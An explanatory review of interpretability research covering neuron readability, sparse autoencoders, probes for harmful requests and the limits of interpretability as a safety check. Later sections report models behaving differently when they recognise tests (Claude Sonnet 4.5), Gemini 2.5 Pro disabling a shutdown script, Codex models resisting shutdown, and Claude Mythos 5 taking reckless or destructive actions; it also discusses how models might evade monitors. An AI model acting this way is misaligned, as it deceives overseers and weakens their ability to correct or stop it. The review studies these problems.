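*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) directly compares neurons with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the model's output, without training anything or labelling any examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with these neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for patterns therefore looks sensible for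 detection, at least when labelled examples are available.

Studying individual neurons revealed more about unlearning. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models did worse on the test, so a developer who looked only at scores would have thought the training had worked. Anyone who uses representation engineering for unlearning should run the same check.

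### Cammarata's evidence that neurons are readable

The best recent evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott comes from Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early research into the cat-and-car neuron and is now at the AI startup Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued that he and his colleagues had been wrong about superposition in InceptionV1. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons also has a simpler explanation, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. The team never showed another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other published example.

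Cammarata attributes the remaining messiness in InceptionV1 to flaws in its design. When he first studied the network, he found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He has since trained a version of the same size on the same data, with modern design improvements, and finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together.

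Language models are the harder test. Their neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so Cammarata counts each direction, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much more interpretable the neurons have become.

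Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends a lot on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most neurons that still look polysemantic. Another neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes, and cautions against relying on them too heavily. A sceptic might add that people can find a connection between almost any two things once they know that one neuron responds to both.

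Shone and Dunlap reduce this worry by looking at how neurons affect the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

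*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether descriptions of neurons can predict anything. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons belong to groups called experts and a component called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The team kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

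The team then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text apart from passages that made the neuron fire. The descriptions also helped in writing new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. These are the kinds of tests Casper asked for. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, though, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, most random passages will be unrelated to it.

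### What happens as models grow

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, so their result can't show how sparsity changes with size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

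In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no router to choose among experts.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
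| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Describing each of the 286,000 neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words for a single token, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that explanations get unmanageably long. But in every model family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Arora and colleagues also needed only about 100 neurons for their grammar task, because they were trying to control one behaviour rather than preserve everything the model predicts.

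inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model alone, a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the 2.9% limit, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests. None of this tests Cammarata's 90% estimate, since a neuron can be easy to describe whether or not the model needs it for a given token. The group plans to test that estimate next.

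### Why readable neurons are not an explained model

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Others were unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. All three responded before the companion paper appeared in November, so there is now more evidence than Potts's description of the essay as a hunch suggests.

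Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function he can name. To explain a model, researchers would also have to say how those neurons work together. Even for the car detector in InceptionV1, the team had to read the weights that connected the window and wheel neurons as well as name them. The 286,000 active neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and although many of these don't interact directly, nobody can check them all by hand. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

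Language models also contain parts other than neurons, such as attention, which moves information between words. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata that the neurons are probably free of superposition, but she expects something like it in the residual stream, where space is scarcer. If she is right, researchers who could read every neuron would still have to untangle the signals that pass between them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results carry over to models with secret designs, but considers it reasonable to expect that some of the work will.

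The rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott remain a problem too. A 2.9% rise in average loss can hide large errors on a few tokens. If every token started with the same loss, the figure would also fit a model whose loss was unchanged on 99% of tokens and nearly four times as high on the other 1%. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their descriptions work best for strong activations. One example is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A short description that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly every time the neuron fired, but it would omit the second role.

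## Nanda: why interpretability cannot by itself show that a model is safe

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For months it judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of dictionary entries. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of 2024 because it was unclear what a better score would let anyone do. The team then looked for a practical task on which SAEs should have an advantage.

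### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, to recognise when a user wants a chatbot's help with something harmful. To make intent harder to read from the wording, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards) to some harmful requests. They made other requests harmless without changing the alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained.

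The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that were absent from training. The team expected SAEs to do well here because a plain probe uses the whole layer, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful dictionary entries should be less likely to do this.

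But the plain probes did better. They scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe that used a single SAE entry couldn't properly sort even the training prompts. With about 20 entries, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

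The team also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, instead of the original activations, x. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have shown it.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this difference and others like it, which probably helped the plain probes too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well.

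A single experiment can't show that SAEs are a dead end. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task. But Kantamneni and colleagues got broadly similar results on many datasets, and other groups reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat simpler methods should be easier to find. Their team stopped prioritising basic SAE research, though it kept using SAEs to explore unexplained behaviour.

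### What an SAE leaves out

Researchers can measure how much an SAE loses by running the model's remaining layers on the SAE's reconstruction. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-4, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, called this the best result he knew of in 2024. He guessed that most SAEs of the time reduced performance to that of a model trained with between 1 and 10% of the computing power, or even less. His figures are rough, and they describe the effect of an SAE at just one layer.

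Many papers reported scores above 90% for the same kind of test, because they used a more forgiving scale. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with the SAE in place, and rises to 13 if researchers replace the layer's activations with zeros. The share of the loss that the SAE "recovers" is

1 − (3 − 2) / (13 − 2) ≈ 91%

This sounds better than it is, because replacing a whole layer with zeros wrecks the model, and almost anything looks good by comparison. A rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability.

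Accurate reconstruction isn't enough either. The model's own neurons reproduce its activations perfectly without explaining them, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. The reconstruction error still matters for safety because it contains real information. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team in December 2025, points out that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error. A developer who reads every entry in an SAE's dictionary may therefore still miss a concept that the model uses.

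### Why finding nothing proves little

In his May 2025 essay, Nanda doubted that interpretability will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), partly because interpretability tools make errors. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Researchers have no independent way to know what a model is really doing, so they can't check how much their tools have missed. If a feature is spread across many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, they may not notice it, though Cammarata's findings would ease this worry. Nanda also thinks models combine some clean, understandable structure with a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. He guesses that deception would be part of the clean structure, but he isn't sure.

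A tool that finds a deceptive mechanism can give developers good evidence that a model is dangerous, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that a tool detects 70 of them with no false alarms. It clears the other 30 along with the 900 honest models, so a model that passes still has about a 3% chance of being deceptive. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the tool would have to catch more than 99 of the 100. Developers can estimate the detection rate on models in which they have planted deception, but the tool could be much worse at detecting deception that arises on its own.

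One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, where deception might be hiding. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covers. Researchers might also misread a hidden mechanism as harmless and keep it, because the exact numbers in an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that the labels on its entries leave out.

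A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers' tools can't read them.

Nanda has similar doubts about representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Asked whether it changed his view, he said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. His own team's probes scored nearly perfectly on new jailbreaks, but the experiment kept the same model and the same definition of harm, so the result doesn't contradict his view.

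### Black-box methods and automated researchers

Nanda argues that people apply a double standard when they turn to interpretability because black-box tests are unreliable. A model can fool black-box tests, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer. But interpretability has its own flaws, which don't look any easier to fix, and black-box tests can be improved. Developers can have a second model read the first one's reasoning, or edit that reasoning so that the first model proceeds as if it had already ruled out being tested. They can also question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

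Nanda would probably start by reading the written reasoning of the first very powerful systems. On tasks near the limit of its ability, a model likely has to write down intermediate steps, which makes it harder to leave out the important ones. A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, agreed with most of the essay but thought future models might reason in a form that people can't read. If so, developers would lose one of the best black-box methods, and interpretability might become more valuable.

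Nanda acknowledges that research is hard to forecast and limits his pessimism to what human scientists can do. He can't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI researchers worked on interpretability, which he thinks could well happen before superintelligence arrives. They might inspect every entry in an SAE's dictionary or invent something better. This exception matters more now than when he wrote it, because AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. Even so, Nanda thinks developers should probably prioritize using such AIs to supervise other systems.

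### Checks that fail in different ways

Nanda concludes that developers should combine several imperfect checks, including interpretability. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same cases. If two checks each miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous outputs and their errors are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, and only 10 get through. If both miss the same outputs, all 100 get through.

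Two behavioural tests might fail together because the model detects that both are tests. A probe may fail for other reasons, so it can be worth having even if it is less accurate. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda hoped that getting the early stages right would let developers be fairly confident that one system wasn't sabotaging them, and perhaps more confident in the next, but he added that this might not happen.

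The arrangement of the checks matters too. Developers have to monitor a deployed model all the time, so Nanda suggests using cheap probes first and running a more expensive check only when a probe flags an output. If the two checks above worked in this order, with independent errors, the probe would flag 900 of the 1,000 dangerous outputs and the second check would confirm 810 of those. The other 190 would get through, more than with either check alone. This arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms, but developers would have to make the probe very sensitive.

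### The Sonnet 4.5 audit

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained the low deception rates it found.

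Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to remove the awareness with a steering vector. They recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference:

v = x(test) − x(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations during the alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, covers the effects on honeypots (scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving) and on longer conversations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when researchers tried to suppress its awareness of being tested.

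The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because the vector removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because the vector may have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions this possibility in a footnote, though Nanda's team doesn't think it happened. The post also says that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depended on which vector the researchers used. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason to distrust the 0%, and the test scores alone could not have done that.

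### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team used this audit as its main example when it announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering. It now starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, then picks a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models and tries the simplest methods first. In the Sonnet audit, SAEs did not beat a vector made from one pair of prompts, although a year earlier the team would have predicted that SAEs would help. Nanda now thinks SAEs are good for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is going on, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

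Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve looking inside the model. In another case, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

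The Sonnet audit is an awkward example for the team's method because, by the team's own account, the steering work began when the Anthropic researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds measurable tasks useful for checking final results but not particularly helpful along the way. The team replies that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so other researchers need more guardrails.

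Anthropic continues to use internal measurements in its audits. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suggests that the most innovative part of the Mythos card may be how it combines these measurements with an open discussion of the limits of oversight. Claude Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. This is useful to developers because a model that doesn't realise it is crossing a line may need a different remedy from one that does. Mythos 5 also doesn't always say when it recognises a test, so reading its reasoning would miss some cases. But Anthropic's summary still compares the model with its predecessors mainly by their behaviour in tests.

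### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn gives up too much. The critic who called the approach a trap worries that researchers will pursue task scores at the expense of understanding. His example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model might report something that isn't there. Researchers could adopt such a method because it scores well, yet learn little about how the model being described works.

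The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the hidden-goal experiment of Marks and colleagues did. This answer works for that experiment, but researchers can still choose a bad proxy task. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of these statements but would miss a model that lied more carefully. The team recommends checking for these gaps regularly, but as another reviewer objected, it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task no longer measured progress toward the real goal.

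Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares black-box experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from today's models. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

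Gao counters that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures proposed, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he points to a 2022 circuit with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

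That is a large improvement, but Gao's team got it by training new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao thinks researchers could extend the method to existing models, and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as a step towards larger ones. A commenter objected that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require accounting for all of its detail, to rule out hidden structure elsewhere. The commenter wondered how Gao's aim differed from the pragmatic one if he would settle for less than certainty.

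Richard Ngo, who had defended curiosity-driven research against Segerie, also objected to the team's emphasis on work that produces benefits within ten years. Shah replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. Gao accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but considers the potential benefits large enough to justify trying.
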